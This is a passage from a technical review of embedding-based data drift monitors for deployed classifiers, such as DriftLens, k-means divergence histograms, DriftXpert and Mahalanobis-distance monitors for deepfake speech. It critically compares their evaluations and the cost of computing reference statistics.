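The evaluation has 17 cases, each a combination of a dataset, a network and a kind of drift. In 12, the drift is a class absent from training, such as articles on science and technology for a classifier trained only on world news, business and sport. In another, a class from the training data gains new subtopics. The other four use blurred photographs, faces from ethnic groups missing from the training data, speakers with unfamiliar accents, and biographies in which the link between gender and occupation is reversed.

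Greco and colleagues mixed 5, 10, 15 or 20% of drifted inputs into each window, except for the blur, where they blurred that percentage of the pixels in every image. They tested 100 windows at each level, plus 100 without drift, and averaged the results over five runs. Window sizes were 500, 1,000 and 2,000 for the larger datasets and 250, 500 and 1,000 for the smaller ones.

Four rival tests, with a significance level of 5%, received the same embeddings:

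- maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)
- the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test (KS)
- the Cramér–von Mises test (CVM)
- the least-squares density difference (LSDD), which estimates the squared gap between two probability densities.

The score is the harmonic mean of two numbers, the share $A_0$ of drift-free windows without an alarm and the average detection rate $\bar A$ over the four levels of drift:

$$\mathrm{HDD} = \frac{2}{1/A_0+1/\bar A}.$$

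A test that always raises an alarm scores 0, as it does under the score of Castellani and colleagues. A test that misses every 5% share but makes no other mistakes scores 0.86.

For ten of the cases, the average scores were as follows.

| Datasets | DriftLens | MMD | KS | LSDD | CVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Smaller | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

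The other seven cases repeat some of the experiments with different networks. In these, DriftLens averaged 0.91 on larger datasets, followed by MMD at 0.79. On smaller datasets, DriftLens averaged 0.74 and MMD 0.72. DriftLens's performance depends heavily on the encoder. On STL-10, it averaged 0.98 with a Vision Transformer but only 0.61 with VGG16, an older image network with which MMD averaged 0.80.

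Greco and colleagues count DriftLens as the best method in 15 of the 17 cases. It was particularly good at detecting drift that affected only a small share of the data. When science articles made up 10% of a window of 500 news articles, DriftLens detected the drift in every window, while the other methods detected it in 10 to 22% of windows.

Its weakest results came from FairFace, where the task is to identify gender from photographs of faces and the drift consists of East and Southeast Asian faces, and from Common Voice, where the task is to identify gender from speech and the drift consists of new accents. These are the detection rates of DriftLens:

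| Dataset and window | 5% drifted | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, 500 | 2% | 7% | 27% | 64% |
| FairFace, 2,000 | 6% | 48% | 96% | 100% |
| Common Voice, 500 | 7% | 17% | 27% | 42% |
| Common Voice, 2,000 | 42% | 75% | 95% | 99% |

For handwritten digits with windows of 1,000, the printed detection rates of 58% and 85% for the two largest shares look like a copying error. They are inconsistent with the printed score of 0.92, and the same two numbers appear in the Common Voice results.

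These scores almost certainly reflect only the distance for the whole window, not the class distances. In the news experiment, discarding 25% of the resampled distances led to alarms on exactly 25% of drift-free windows. The rate would very probably have been higher if exceeding any of the three class thresholds had also triggered an alarm. The experiments therefore show how well a Gaussian comparison of whole windows detects drift, but not whether comparing class by class detects more.

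### Why the rival tests raised so many false alarms

In some cases the competing methods flagged nearly every drift-free window. The table shows the percentage of drift-free windows with a false alarm, from the smallest window size to the largest.

| Dataset | MMD | KS | LSDD | CVM | DriftLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (articles) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 3 |
| FairFace | 25, 85, 99 | 61, 100, 100 | 15, 69, 100 | 58, 97, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
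| Common Voice | 86, 100, 100 | 90, 100, 100 | 98, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 3, 7, 16 |
| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | 17, 94, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 2, 39 | 100, 100, 100 | 8, 11, 16 |

These failures account for more than half of DriftLens's lead on the larger datasets. Without FairFace and Common Voice, DriftLens would average 0.96 and KS, the next-best method, would average 0.86.

If the reference and the windows came from the same distribution, the false-alarm rate would not depend on the window size. Here it rises steeply as the window grows, which suggests a small but permanent difference between them. The most likely cause is that the rival tests took their reference embeddings from the training set (or a sample of it, for the slower tests), where neural collapse is stronger than on new data. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the documentation for the software library that supplied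 these tests, similarly warns that a detector can become too sensitive if a preprocessing step was trained on the reference data. It recommends a held-out reference set. Rabanser and colleagues used one when they compared shifted images with validation images.

DriftLens also takes its reference from the training set, but its thresholds come from the test set, so they already include the usual gap between training data and new data. This is an advantage, but the competing methods could have had it too, with a held-out reference or resampled thresholds. The comparison doesn't show how much of DriftLens's lead is due to the Fréchet distance and how much to better calibration.

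Class shares may also have contributed to the false alarms. Greco and colleagues gave each drift-free window equal numbers of every class. If the historical data are unbalanced, such a window differs from them in $P(y)$, and an alarm is strictly correct. Greco and colleagues suspect this happened on 20 Newsgroups, where they replaced the Fréchet distance with four other distances between Gaussians. With windows of 1,000, all four distances raised an alarm on every drift-free window, although their thresholds also came from the test set. But imbalance can't explain the competing detectors' false alarms on the same dataset, because those detectors used balanced reference sets.

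The experiment with other distances also comes closest to a fair test of the Fréchet distance. Over five datasets, the Fréchet distance averaged 0.95, compared with 0.76 for the Mahalanobis distance, which divides shifts of the mean by the normal spread. Nearly all of that difference comes from 20 Newsgroups. On the other four datasets, Fréchet averaged 0.97 and Mahalanobis 0.95.

### What the class curves and prototypes add

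DriftLens plots each window's distances on a chart, with one curve for the whole window and one for each class. Greco and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier trained on photographs of forests, glaciers, mountains, buildings and streets. When sea images arrived, the curves for glaciers and mountains rose most, those for buildings and streets rose moderately, and the curve for forests hardly moved. The classifier was probably labelling most of the sea images as glaciers or mountains.

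Drifted inputs can be much more concentrated in one predicted class than in the whole window. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show the sea, and the classifier labels 60 of them "glacier", along with 180 images of real glaciers. Sea images then make up 10% of the window but 25% of the glacier group.

The curve for the whole window also followed the amount of drift over time. Its rank correlation with the injected share was 0.99 when the share grew steadily, 0.88 for sudden drift and 0.85 for drift that came and went. In the last two cases, the injected share was either 0 or 40%, which are fairly easy to tell apart. Those correlations are about as high as they can be, since the distances within each level vary by chance.

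To find out what changed, an operator can ask for typical examples, which Greco and colleagues call prototypes. DriftLens applies k-means to the embeddings assigned to one class, tries different numbers of clusters (from 2 to 10 in the experiments) and keeps the number that gives the best-separated clusters. It then shows the inputs nearest to each centroid. For historical glacier images, the two clusters were glaciers in winter and in summer. In a window with 20% sea images, one cluster contained glaciers from both seasons and the other contained sea images, which an operator could see from four images per cluster.

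In the training data for the biographies, all nurses were women and everyone else was a man. When the genders were reversed, the "nurse" curve rose most, and the prototypes for that class included female professors and journalists. These prototypes show that the classifier had learned to use gender, which the distance alone could not show.

Greco and colleagues measure cluster quality by purity, the share of inputs that belong to the majority type (drifted or normal) in their cluster. Purity ranged from 0.73 to 0.92, which they consider good. But purity is high whenever drifted inputs are rare. A window of 2,000 images with 10% sea images contains 360 real glaciers and 200 sea images. If the classifier labeled half of the sea images as glaciers, a clustering that failed to separate them from the real glaciers would still have a purity of $360/460=0.78$. The reported purity for this window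 size and share is 0.79. Without knowing how many sea images the classifier labeled as glaciers, we can't tell how well the clustering separated the two, so the published examples are better evidence than the purity scores.

### Limits of the Gaussian comparison

Real embeddings are not Gaussian. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) cites evidence that the image embeddings usually used with the Fréchet distance fail tests of normality. A classifier's embeddings form several separate clusters, so a single Gaussian fits the whole window especially poorly. A separate Gaussian for each class is more plausible.

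Greco and colleagues argue that the Gaussian assumption did not harm detection in their experiments. It should not cause many false alarms either, since the thresholds come from real windows and not from a Gaussian formula. However, the Fréchet distance cannot detect a change that preserves the mean and covariance. *FLD+* (2024) describes a mixture of four Gaussians with the same overall mean and covariance as a single Gaussian, so the distance between them is 0. In one dimension, a class whose values have a standard normal distribution could split into two tight groups near −1 and 1 without changing the distance.

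Yang tested changes of this general kind on text embeddings in *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams*. When drift rearranged the embeddings without moving their centroid, a method based on the connections between nearby points reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.782 for MMD, the best of six conventional detectors. The conventional detectors were better when only the mix of subtopics changed, so the new method complements them.

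Small classes cause a different problem. In the STL-10 experiments, a window of 250 images has about 28 per class across nine classes, but DriftLens used 75 directions for each class. Greco and colleagues recommend using no more directions than there are inputs per class, or about 28 here. The resampled thresholds have the same defect, which partly compensates for it, but only while class shares stay the same. If a class drops from 333 inputs per window to 111, its expected distance rises from about 5 to about 15 through sampling noise alone, assuming 75 independent dimensions of variance 1. Its curve would probably cross the threshold even though its images had not changed. Greco and colleagues tested only windows with balanced normal data, which they list as a limitation.

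The inputs are grouped by the classifier's predictions, which drift can make wrong, so a class's curve may reflect unusual inputs that belong to another class. In the biography experiment, the classifier mistook women in other occupations for nurses, yet the curves for those occupations hardly moved. An operator who looked only for raised curves might collect new training examples of nurses, when the classifier mainly needed examples of female professors, lawyers and journalists. The prototypes help to avoid this mistake, but not if the misclassified inputs have embeddings like those of real nurses, because then no curve rises and the operator has no reason to ask for prototypes.

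### No credit for ignoring harmless drift

The benchmark treats every injected change as drift that a monitor should detect. This is reasonable when the change is a new class, since the classifier gets every such input wrong. It is less clearly reasonable for blurred photographs. DriftLens raised an alarm on every window even when the blur covered only 5% of each image, and the benchmark counts all of these alarms as correct. But a classifier of animals and vehicles can probably still recognise a horse when 5% of the picture is slightly blurred. If so, an operator who wants to know about lost accuracy would call them false alarms.

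The same uncertainty applies to the low detection rates on FairFace. The classifier had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.95 on ordinary test faces, but Greco and colleagues don't give its score on the new faces. If the classifier was just as good at identifying the gender of East Asian people, DriftLens was correct not to raise an alarm. If the classifier was much worse, DriftLens missed a harmful change in most of the smaller windows.

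Labelling a few inputs could settle such cases. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones, labelling the inputs it most confidently identifies as new, and checking the original classifier's accuracy on them. An operator could label DriftLens's prototypes instead, since they are few and the operator has to look at them anyway.

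## How do monitors use clusters found in the data, and distances of single inputs?

DriftLens groups embeddings by predicted class and runs k-means only to find examples for the operator. A monitor can instead use k-means to define the groups. This needs no labels, and the clusters may be finer than the classes or mix inputs from several of them. The monitor can then count how many inputs fall into each cluster, or measure how far each input lies from the nearest cluster centre.

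### Counting inputs per cluster

Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, describe a counting method that the company Fiddler AI built into its monitoring platform. An ordinary histogram doesn't work for embeddings, because ten intervals in each of 300 dimensions would give $10^{300}$ cells. K-means replaces them with a handful:

1. Run k-means on the reference embeddings and keep the $k$ centroids.
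2. Compute the share of reference inputs that lie nearest to each centroid.
3. For each window of new inputs, compute the shares with the same centroids.
4. Measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two lists of shares.

If $P$ and $Q$ are the two lists and $M$ is their average, this divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

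It is 0 when the shares are identical and at most $\log 2\approx 0.69$. These bounds make values comparable across datasets, as *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) points out.

Suppose k-means finds three clusters in a company's customer messages, with 50% about billing, 30% about delivery and 20% about returns. In a new window the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%, so the average distribution $M$ is 40%, 30% and 30%. The two Kullback–Leibler terms are 0.0305 and 0.0288, and their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0.030. This is far below the maximum of 0.69, but in drift-free windows of 1,000 messages, the divergence would be below 0.0008 about 95% of the time.

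Gupta and colleagues let the user choose the alarm threshold, but a fixed threshold can be badly wrong. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* discusses this problem for the population stability index, the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions. By a common rule, an index below 0.10 means little change and an index of 0.25 or more requires action. However, if there is no drift and the reference set is much larger than the window, the index multiplied by the window size approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, where $k$ is the number of clusters. With ten clusters and windows of 100 inputs, the index therefore exceeds 0.10 in about 35% of windows even without drift. With windows of 10,000 inputs, an index of 0.01 is overwhelming evidence of a change, but it counts as little change under the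 rule.

Counting the inputs in each cluster can reveal changes that an average distance does not show. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) compares ten successive groups of comments by code reviewers. The average cosine distance from the centre of the first group barely changed, from 0.677 to 0.686, but the shares of comments in eight k-means clusters changed significantly ($p \approx 3\times10^{-7}$).

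### Sensitivity tests and deployment

Gupta and colleagues tried six text embeddings on newsgroup posts, online comments and Amazon food reviews. For the posts and comments, they created drift by drawing more or fewer texts from chosen categories. For the reviews, they compared 2006 and 2007 with later years. They used ten clusters and limited every embedding to 300 dimensions.

The divergence responded well to drift with Universal Sentence Encoder and OpenAI's Ada-001 and Ada-002, although none of the three was consistently best. It responded poorly with Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a vector. With BERT and TF-IDF, which represents a text by its weighted word frequencies, it responded well in some cases and poorly in others.

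Adding clusters raised the divergence, but the gains flattened out between 6 and 10 clusters. Lengthening the embeddings also helped only up to around 256 dimensions, even for Ada-002, which has 1,536. One suspected reason is that long embeddings store much of their information redundantly, but the fixed number of clusters could also explain the result.

A larger divergence doesn't always make drift easier to detect. Splitting a cluster in two can never lower the divergence, by the data-processing inequality, but it adds noise. With $k$ clusters and a window of $n$ inputs, the expected divergence without drift is about $(k-1)/(8n)$, which grows with the number of clusters. Gupta and colleagues recommend using as many clusters as possible while keeping enough inputs in each to measure reliably. Their simulated drift suits the method because changing the mix of categories moves inputs from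 one cluster to another.

During 18 months of deployment, one customer, an online design platform, monitored the queries that users typed into its search bar. The reference set had 500,000 queries, and the monitor processed 1.3 million more in daily windows over two and a half months. In the fifth week the divergence rose and stayed high. Most of the increase came from a single cluster, which contained gibberish and queries in languages other than English. That week, the platform had changed how its data pipeline handled such queries.

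Users wanted to know what each cluster meant, so the developers added typical examples and a list of each cluster's most distinctive words. They also added a two-dimensional map of the embeddings. These additions help diagnose a change, but someone still has to find out whether it matters.

### General-purpose embeddings and harmless drift

The embeddings in these tests come from general-purpose language models, not from the monitored classifier, so the argument that an encoder discards information its classifier doesn't use does not apply. Suppose a classifier sorts product reviews into positive and negative, and customers start buying less coffee and more dog food. A general-purpose embedding would probably separate the two products, so the cluster shares would change and the monitor could raise an alarm even if the classifier were just as accurate as before.

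In one demonstration, Gupta and colleagues trained a classifier on Ada-002 embeddings of newsgroup posts, so the monitored embeddings were the classifier's input, not a representation it had learned. The divergence was highest when all new posts were about religion, one of the five classes in the training data. Gupta and colleagues don't report whether the classifier became less accurate.

They propose choosing an embedding by its sensitivity to drift. An embedding that ignored the switch from coffee to dog food would therefore rank lower, although an operator who wants to avoid false alarms might prefer it. The algorithm also allows an operator to use the classifier's own embedding instead. The design platform came closer to doing this because its encoder, which produced an embedding of 384 numbers, was a network trained on the platform's own data.

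### Outliers in a frozen latent space

In *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026) cluster the classifier's own embeddings, which they call its latent space. Their system, DriftXpert, detects attacks on computer networks. A small neural network takes 50 features of each connection, such as its duration and packet lengths, computes an embedding of 32 numbers, and classifies the connection as benign or an attack.

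To look for drift, DriftXpert freezes the encoder and runs k-means on the embeddings. Zha and colleagues recommend between one and three clusters per class, and use five clusters for their two classes. The monitor computes each embedding's squared distance $D$ to its centroid and treats an input as an outlier if

$$D > \mathrm{mean}(D)+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sd}(D),$$

where the mean and standard deviation come from historical data. It then divides the share of outliers in recent data by the share in historical data. A ratio well above 1 triggers retraining.

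They tested this on two public datasets, CICIDS-2017 and CICIDS-2018, and on traffic from a large company. In the public data, they created "local" drift by splitting traffic of the same types into two sets with different distributions, and "global" drift by adding new types of attack. The table shows their published counts summed over all clusters. For the company, it covers only the most affected cluster. The last column gives the share of attacks that the original classifier caught in historical and in recent data.

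| Data | Outliers, historical | Outliers, recent | Ratio | Attacks caught, historical and recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS-2017, local | 15.3% | 61.2% | 4.0 | 100%, 29% |
| CICIDS-2018, local | 0.6% | 2.4% | 3.9 | 100%, 0% |
| CICIDS-2017, global | 1.5% | 16.6% | 10.7 | 100%, 40% |
| CICIDS-2018, global | 0.9% | 16.0% | 17.4 | 100%, 26% |
| Company network | 0.9% | 18.7% | 20.4 | 95%, 89% |

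The ratio rose in every case, but it was a poor guide to how much the classifier's performance fell. It was highest for the company, where the classifier lost only six percentage points on attacks and got slightly better at recognising benign traffic. It was lowest for local drift in CICIDS-2018, where the classifier missed almost every attack. Judging by its scores there, attacks made up roughly 40% of the test data. Only 2.4% of inputs were outliers, so if the monitored data had a similar mix, most of the missed attacks must have been within the normal distance of a centroid.

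The ratio is also unstable when historical outliers are rare. One cluster in CICIDS-2018 had a ratio of 297, but its historical share came from a single outlier among 2,696 inputs. With two such outliers, the ratio would have been about 149. Without drift, chance alone would put the ratio above 1 about half the time, though Zha and colleagues argue that any ratio above 1 is evidence of drift.

How they set $\alpha$ adds to the problem. For the company network they chose 3.5, the value at which the ratio peaked. They describe this choice as using only historical data, but the ratio also depends on recent data. Choosing the value with the highest ratio makes drift look larger, even when there is none.

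Zha and colleagues suggest that operators save work by labelling only the inputs that the monitor flags, which in one company sample were 1,357 of 42,875. This works only if most flagged inputs have drifted. Under local drift, the average of the precision for drifted inputs and the precision for normal inputs was 0.50, which they attribute to the rarity of drifted inputs. But if nearly all unflagged inputs were normal, an average of 0.50 means hardly any flagged inputs had drifted, so most of the labelling would be wasted.

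### Clusters on small devices

The monitor for edge devices by Luys and Verbeke also uses a fixed encoder, but its clusters are the labelled classes. It uses an orthogonal autoencoder, which is trained with a penalty for redundancy among the numbers in the embedding.

Luys and Verbeke use the silhouette score to choose among trained autoencoders. An input at distance $a$ from the mean of its own class and $b$ from the nearest other class mean scores $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. For example, the score is 0.75 when $a = 1$ and $b = 4$, and 0 when $a = b$. A high average score means that the classes form separate clusters, which is meant to make a new condition easier to notice.

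In the motor test, the sensor took 10,000 vibration readings per second, and the monitor used at most about 224 kilobytes of memory. The device stores the clusters of earlier conditions. When the motor returned to a known speed, the device could switch back to the matching classification layers without collecting new data, which helped it detect the third speed change.

### The Mahalanobis distance

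DriftXpert and the monitor for edge devices judge each input by its distance from a centre before they combine the results. Ordinary distance treats all directions alike, although embeddings usually vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. For an embedding $z$ and a reference group with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is

$$d(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}.$$

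If the reference embeddings have a standard deviation of 2 along one direction and 0.5 along another, an embedding 2 units from the mean has a distance of 1 if it lies along the first direction and 4 if it lies along the second.

The usual limit of three standard deviations fails in high dimensions because a normal input deviates a little in every direction and the deviations add up. In $d$ dimensions, a typical normal input lies about $\sqrt d$ standard deviations from the center, which is 32 for an embedding of 1,024 numbers. Asadi (2026), in *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, tested the effect on tabular data. His monitor fits several Gaussian clusters to normal data and measures the share of inputs in a window that fall outside all of them. With a limit of three standard deviations, its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, on datasets with 36 and 64 features. Setting the limit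 from the chi-squared distribution for the number of dimensions raised the AUC to 1.00 and 0.89, respectively.

Directions with almost no variance can also inflate the distance. Suppose the average variance is 1, but one direction has a variance of 0.0001. A deviation of 0.1 in that direction gives a distance of 10, although the deviation may be irrelevant. A common remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the covariance matrix with one that has the average variance in every direction. If the second matrix makes up 90% of the mixture, the variance in that direction becomes about 0.9 and the distance falls to 0.105.

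### A monitor for deepfake speech

Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, apply the Mahalanobis distance to classifiers that distinguish genuine from synthetic speech. They compute two distances for each recording, one from the genuine training recordings and one from the fake ones, using 90% shrinkage. A recording counts as close to a group if its distance is below the 95th percentile of that group's own training distances. This divides the embedding space into three kinds of region:

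- In the trusted regions, a recording is close to exactly one group, and the system accepts the classifier's decision.
- In the ambiguous region, it is close to both groups.
- In the novel region, it is far from both.

The monitor sends ambiguous and novel recordings to a person for review. It needs no window, so a single strange recording can raise an alert.

The researchers tested four classifiers, combining two architectures (AASIST and MHFA) with two training sets (ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5). They ran each classifier on the test recordings of both benchmarks and on In-the-Wild, a more realistic collection. The table gives the percentage of recordings that raised an alert. The number in brackets is the equal error rate, which is the classifier's error rate at the threshold where its false positive and false negative rates are equal.

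| Classifier and training set | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, ASVspoof 2019 | 17.9 (0.1) | 23.2 (10.9) | 75.5 (7.0) |
| MHFA, ASVspoof 2019 | 21.0 (1.4) | 20.3 (17.5) | 58.3 (7.3) |
| AASIST, ASVspoof 5 | 99.7 (7.8) | 78.0 (3.6) | 90.7 (8.6) |
| MHFA, ASVspoof 5 | 95.1 (18.2) | 81.1 (4.4) | 79.5 (18.2) |

After monitoring, the system accepted fewer than 1% of fakes as genuine in every case, partly because the monitor flagged so many recordings. AASIST trained on ASVspoof 5 accepted 59.4% of the fakes in ASVspoof 2019, and the monitor cut this to 0.15%. But it flagged 99.7% of all recordings there, and flagging the same share at random would have left about 0.18%. The monitor did much better than random flagging on In-the-Wild, where MHFA trained on ASVspoof 5 accepted 61.7% of the fakes. The monitor cut this to 0.02%, while random flagging at the same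 rate would have left 12.7%.

The alert rate is a poor guide to accuracy. When MHFA was trained on ASVspoof 2019 and tested on ASVspoof 5, its equal error rate rose from 1.4% to 17.5%, but the alert rate fell slightly. Many genuine recordings now fell in the region of known fakes instead of the region of genuine speech. The classifier wrongly rejected them, and the monitor raised no alert because it treats the classifier's output in that region as reliable.

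Genuine recordings were also far enough from the reference to raise alerts when the training and test recordings came from the same benchmark. Prokeš and colleagues suspect that the many audio codecs (compression formats) and recording conditions in ASVspoof 5 caused this. Most of these alerts did not correspond to errors. AASIST trained on ASVspoof 5 accepted 32.3% of that benchmark's fakes, and its equal error rate implies that it rejected at most 3.6% of genuine recordings. Its total error rate was therefore at most 32.3%. The monitor flagged 78% of all recordings, so at least 46% were flagged even though the classifier had judged them correctly.

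This is direct evidence that a classifier's embedding can retain changes that don't affect its decisions. The classifier had learned only to separate genuine speech from fakes, but its embedding still varied with other properties of the recordings. However, some of the alerts probably arose only because the thresholds came from training recordings instead of held-out ones.

For AASIST trained on ASVspoof 2019, shrinkage also reduced alerts from 28.1% to 17.9% of that benchmark's test recordings, but for MHFA it increased them from 9.4% to 21.0%. An operator would therefore need to check this setting for each classifier.

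Even a well-calibrated Mahalanobis distance can be smaller for disturbed inputs than for normal ones. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) applies it to the last hidden layer of a network that classifies brain signals. The distance detected three kinds of disturbance, such as shuffled channels, better than scores based on the network's predictions, but it did worse than guessing when a filter removed low frequencies from the signal. This may be because the filter also removed normal variation, which would bring the embeddings closer to the class means. *TrustMix* (2026) finds that averaging Mahalanobis distances from several layers gives a better signal in deep networks than using the last layer alone.

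### An early case from factory inspection

Banf and Steinhagen (2022), in *Supervising The Supervisor*, judged single inputs by their embeddings without assuming a Gaussian distribution. Their classifier detects defects in photographs of steel surfaces. It might label a new type of defect as "non-defect", so the monitor checks only images with that label.

The monitor uses an isolation forest, a set of trees that split the training embeddings at random values of randomly chosen dimensions. An unusual embedding tends to end up alone after few splits. If $h$ is the average number of splits needed to isolate an embedding and $c$ is the expected number for a tree of that size, the embedding's outlier score is $2^{-h/c}$. An embedding that takes the expected number of splits scores 0.5, and one that takes half as many scores 0.71. The monitor flags an embedding if its score is more than 3.5 median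 absolute deviations above the median score of the normal training images. The median absolute deviation is a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect.

Both datasets contained only defects, so Banf and Steinhagen relabelled one type as "non-defect" and another as "defect", and used the remaining types as new defects. They did this with five pairs of types from each dataset. The classifiers were at least 98% accurate on the two types they were trained on, but classified between 31% and 82% of the new defects as non-defects. The monitor caught on average 95% of these mistakes on the first dataset and 82% on the second, although the rate for individual pairs ranged from 49% to 100%.

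These rates are hard to judge without a false-alarm rate, which Banf and Steinhagen don't report. On the first dataset, the scores of new normal images differed significantly from those of the normal training images for all five pairs, so false alarms may have been common. The monitor separated new defects from normal images well when the embedding had 1,024 numbers, but generally did poorly when it had only 8, although the classifier was about equally accurate with both.

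### What each design misses

A histogram of clusters doesn't show movement within a cluster. It also counts every input under the nearest centroid, however far away that is. Suppose a tenth of the customer messages in the earlier example come from an unknown source and all land in the "returns" cluster. The shares become 45%, 27% and 28%, and the divergence is only 0.004. If the unknown messages instead spread over the clusters in the usual proportions, the divergence is 0.

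Monitoring the distance of each input has the opposite weakness. If the share of messages about returns doubles but each one resembles earlier messages, every distance stays normal.

Asadi measured both effects, using windows of up to 500 rows from seven datasets. In one test, he replaced 2% of a window with anomalies. In another, he used only normal rows but drew more from the largest clusters. The table compares his count of outliers with MMD and the k-means histogram from *Concept Drift Detection via Equal Intensity k-means Space Partitioning* (2020), which both test whole distributions. Gupta and colleagues describe the histogram as similar to their own method. For the changed mix, the table covers the three datasets on which nearly all rows stayed within the normal limits.

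| Monitor | AUC with 2% anomalies, average | AUC with a changed mix |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outliers | 0.86 | 0.01 to 0.47 |
| K-means histogram | 0.55 to 0.58 | 0.62 to 1.00 |
| MMD | 0.60 | 0.98 to 1.00 |

Ten anomalies in 500 rows hardly change a histogram, but they clearly raise the outlier count when normal data contain almost no outliers. When the mix changed, the outlier count had an AUC of 0.01, which means that drifted windows almost always had fewer outliers than normal ones. Asadi describes the count as unable to detect this change, but a monitor that also looked for unusually low counts could have detected it. These results come from tables of raw features, and embeddings may behave differently.

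The network-intrusion data suggest that the same trade-off exists for embeddings. In the local drift of CICIDS-2018, where Zha and colleagues found only 2.4% outliers, one cluster's share of the traffic fell from 49% to less than 0.1% and another's rose from 13% to 44%. Their published counts give a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.22 between the old and new shares, more than seven times the value for the customer messages. DriftXpert had already assigned every input to a cluster, so it could have computed this divergence as a second signal with almost no extra computation.

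## What does it cost to compute reference statistics on a large training set?

Most of the monitors described so far compute their reference statistics from the classifier's training data. Castellani and colleagues object that such statistics "could be difficult to compute" for large datasets. They were criticizing monitors like IBM's, which averages the embeddings of all training images.

Monitoring against reference statistics takes four steps: passing the training data through the network, storing the result, calibrating thresholds, and comparing each new window with the reference. An operator does the first three once for each version of the classifier and repeats the fourth for as long as the monitor runs. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the first step processes 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes and produces an embedding of 2,048 numbers for each image.

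### Passing the data through the network

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) reports that this network takes 7.04 milliseconds to classify an image. At that speed, one pass through the training set takes two and a half hours, though processing images in batches would probably be faster.

Training takes far more computation. One version of the network in that paper trained for 700 epochs, and each training step includes a backward pass that takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. An extra forward pass through the data therefore adds about 0.05% to the computation used in training. An operator can't skip this pass by saving the embeddings from the last epoch, because the weights are still changing then and training usually crops or distorts the images at random.

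Castellani and colleagues avoid this pass by learning the centroids, but retraining an existing classifier to learn them takes as much compute as hundreds or thousands of forward passes. Their monitor also needs normal inputs to compute its reference distances. Their largest training set had only 24,421 inputs, too few for the objection to matter.

### Storing the result

A 32-bit number takes up four bytes, so all the embeddings together need $1{,}280{,}000\times2{,}048\times4$ bytes, or about 10.5 GB. Summaries can be much smaller:

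| Stored reference | Size |
|---|---|
| All embeddings | 10.5 GB |
| A random 1% of the embeddings | 105 MB |
| One mean | 8 KB |
| 1,000 class means | 8.2 MB |
| One covariance matrix | 16.8 MB |
| 1,000 class covariance matrices | 16.8 GB |

The summary in the last row, a full covariance matrix for each class, is larger than the data. It would also be unreliable, because each class has only about 1,280 images, too few to estimate a full covariance matrix for 2,048 numbers. A common alternative is to use one covariance matrix for all classes. Together with the class means, it takes 25 MB, about a quarter of the size of ResNet-50's weights.

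DriftLens shrinks the class matrices by keeping only 75 directions per class. Each matrix then takes 22.5 KB, but the monitor must also store the directions, which take 614 KB per class. For 1,000 classes, the total is about 0.64 GB.

### Computing means and covariances in one pass

The monitor doesn't need to hold all the embeddings in memory to compute these summaries. For each embedding $e_i$, it updates a count $n$ and two sums:

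$$s=\sum_i e_i,\qquad S=\sum_i e_ie_i^{\top},\qquad \mu=\frac{s}{n},\qquad \Sigma=\frac{S}{n}-\mu\mu^{\top}.$$

Adding one embedding to $S$ takes about 4.2 million multiplications. Computing that embedding with ResNet-50 takes about 4 billion, so the covariance adds about 0.1% to the computation. Several machines can each process part of the data and add up their sums at the end. Keeping a separate $s$ for each class gives the class means in the same pass.

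The final subtraction can lose precision. If a value has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 0.1, its average square is 1,000,000.01. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers of that size are 0.0625 apart, so the variance of 0.01 disappears. A safer method updates the mean and the deviations from it together:

$$\delta=e_n-\mu_{n-1},\qquad \mu_n=\mu_{n-1}+\frac{\delta}{n},\qquad M_n=M_{n-1}+\delta\,(e_n-\mu_n)^{\top},$$

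and the covariance is $M_n/n$.

The length of the embedding matters more than the number of images, because the covariance matrix grows with the square of the length. In one of their image experiments, Greco and colleagues used embeddings of 8,192 numbers, for which the matrix takes 268 MB. ResNet-50 produces 100,352 numbers before averaging over image positions, and their matrix would take 40 GB. *Balancing Efficiency and Sensitivity in Embedding-Based Concept Drift Detection for Deep Learning* (Bruin, 2025) describes incremental principal component analysis, which keeps a chosen number of directions and adjusts them as data arrive, without ever building the full matrix. Storing 150 directions for the ResNet-50 embedding would take 60 MB.

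### Calibrating thresholds

DriftLens sets its thresholds using 10,000 resampled windows. If it has stored the test embeddings, it can process these windows without running the network again. At 0.2 seconds per window, the longest time Greco and colleagues measured, calibration takes about 33 minutes.

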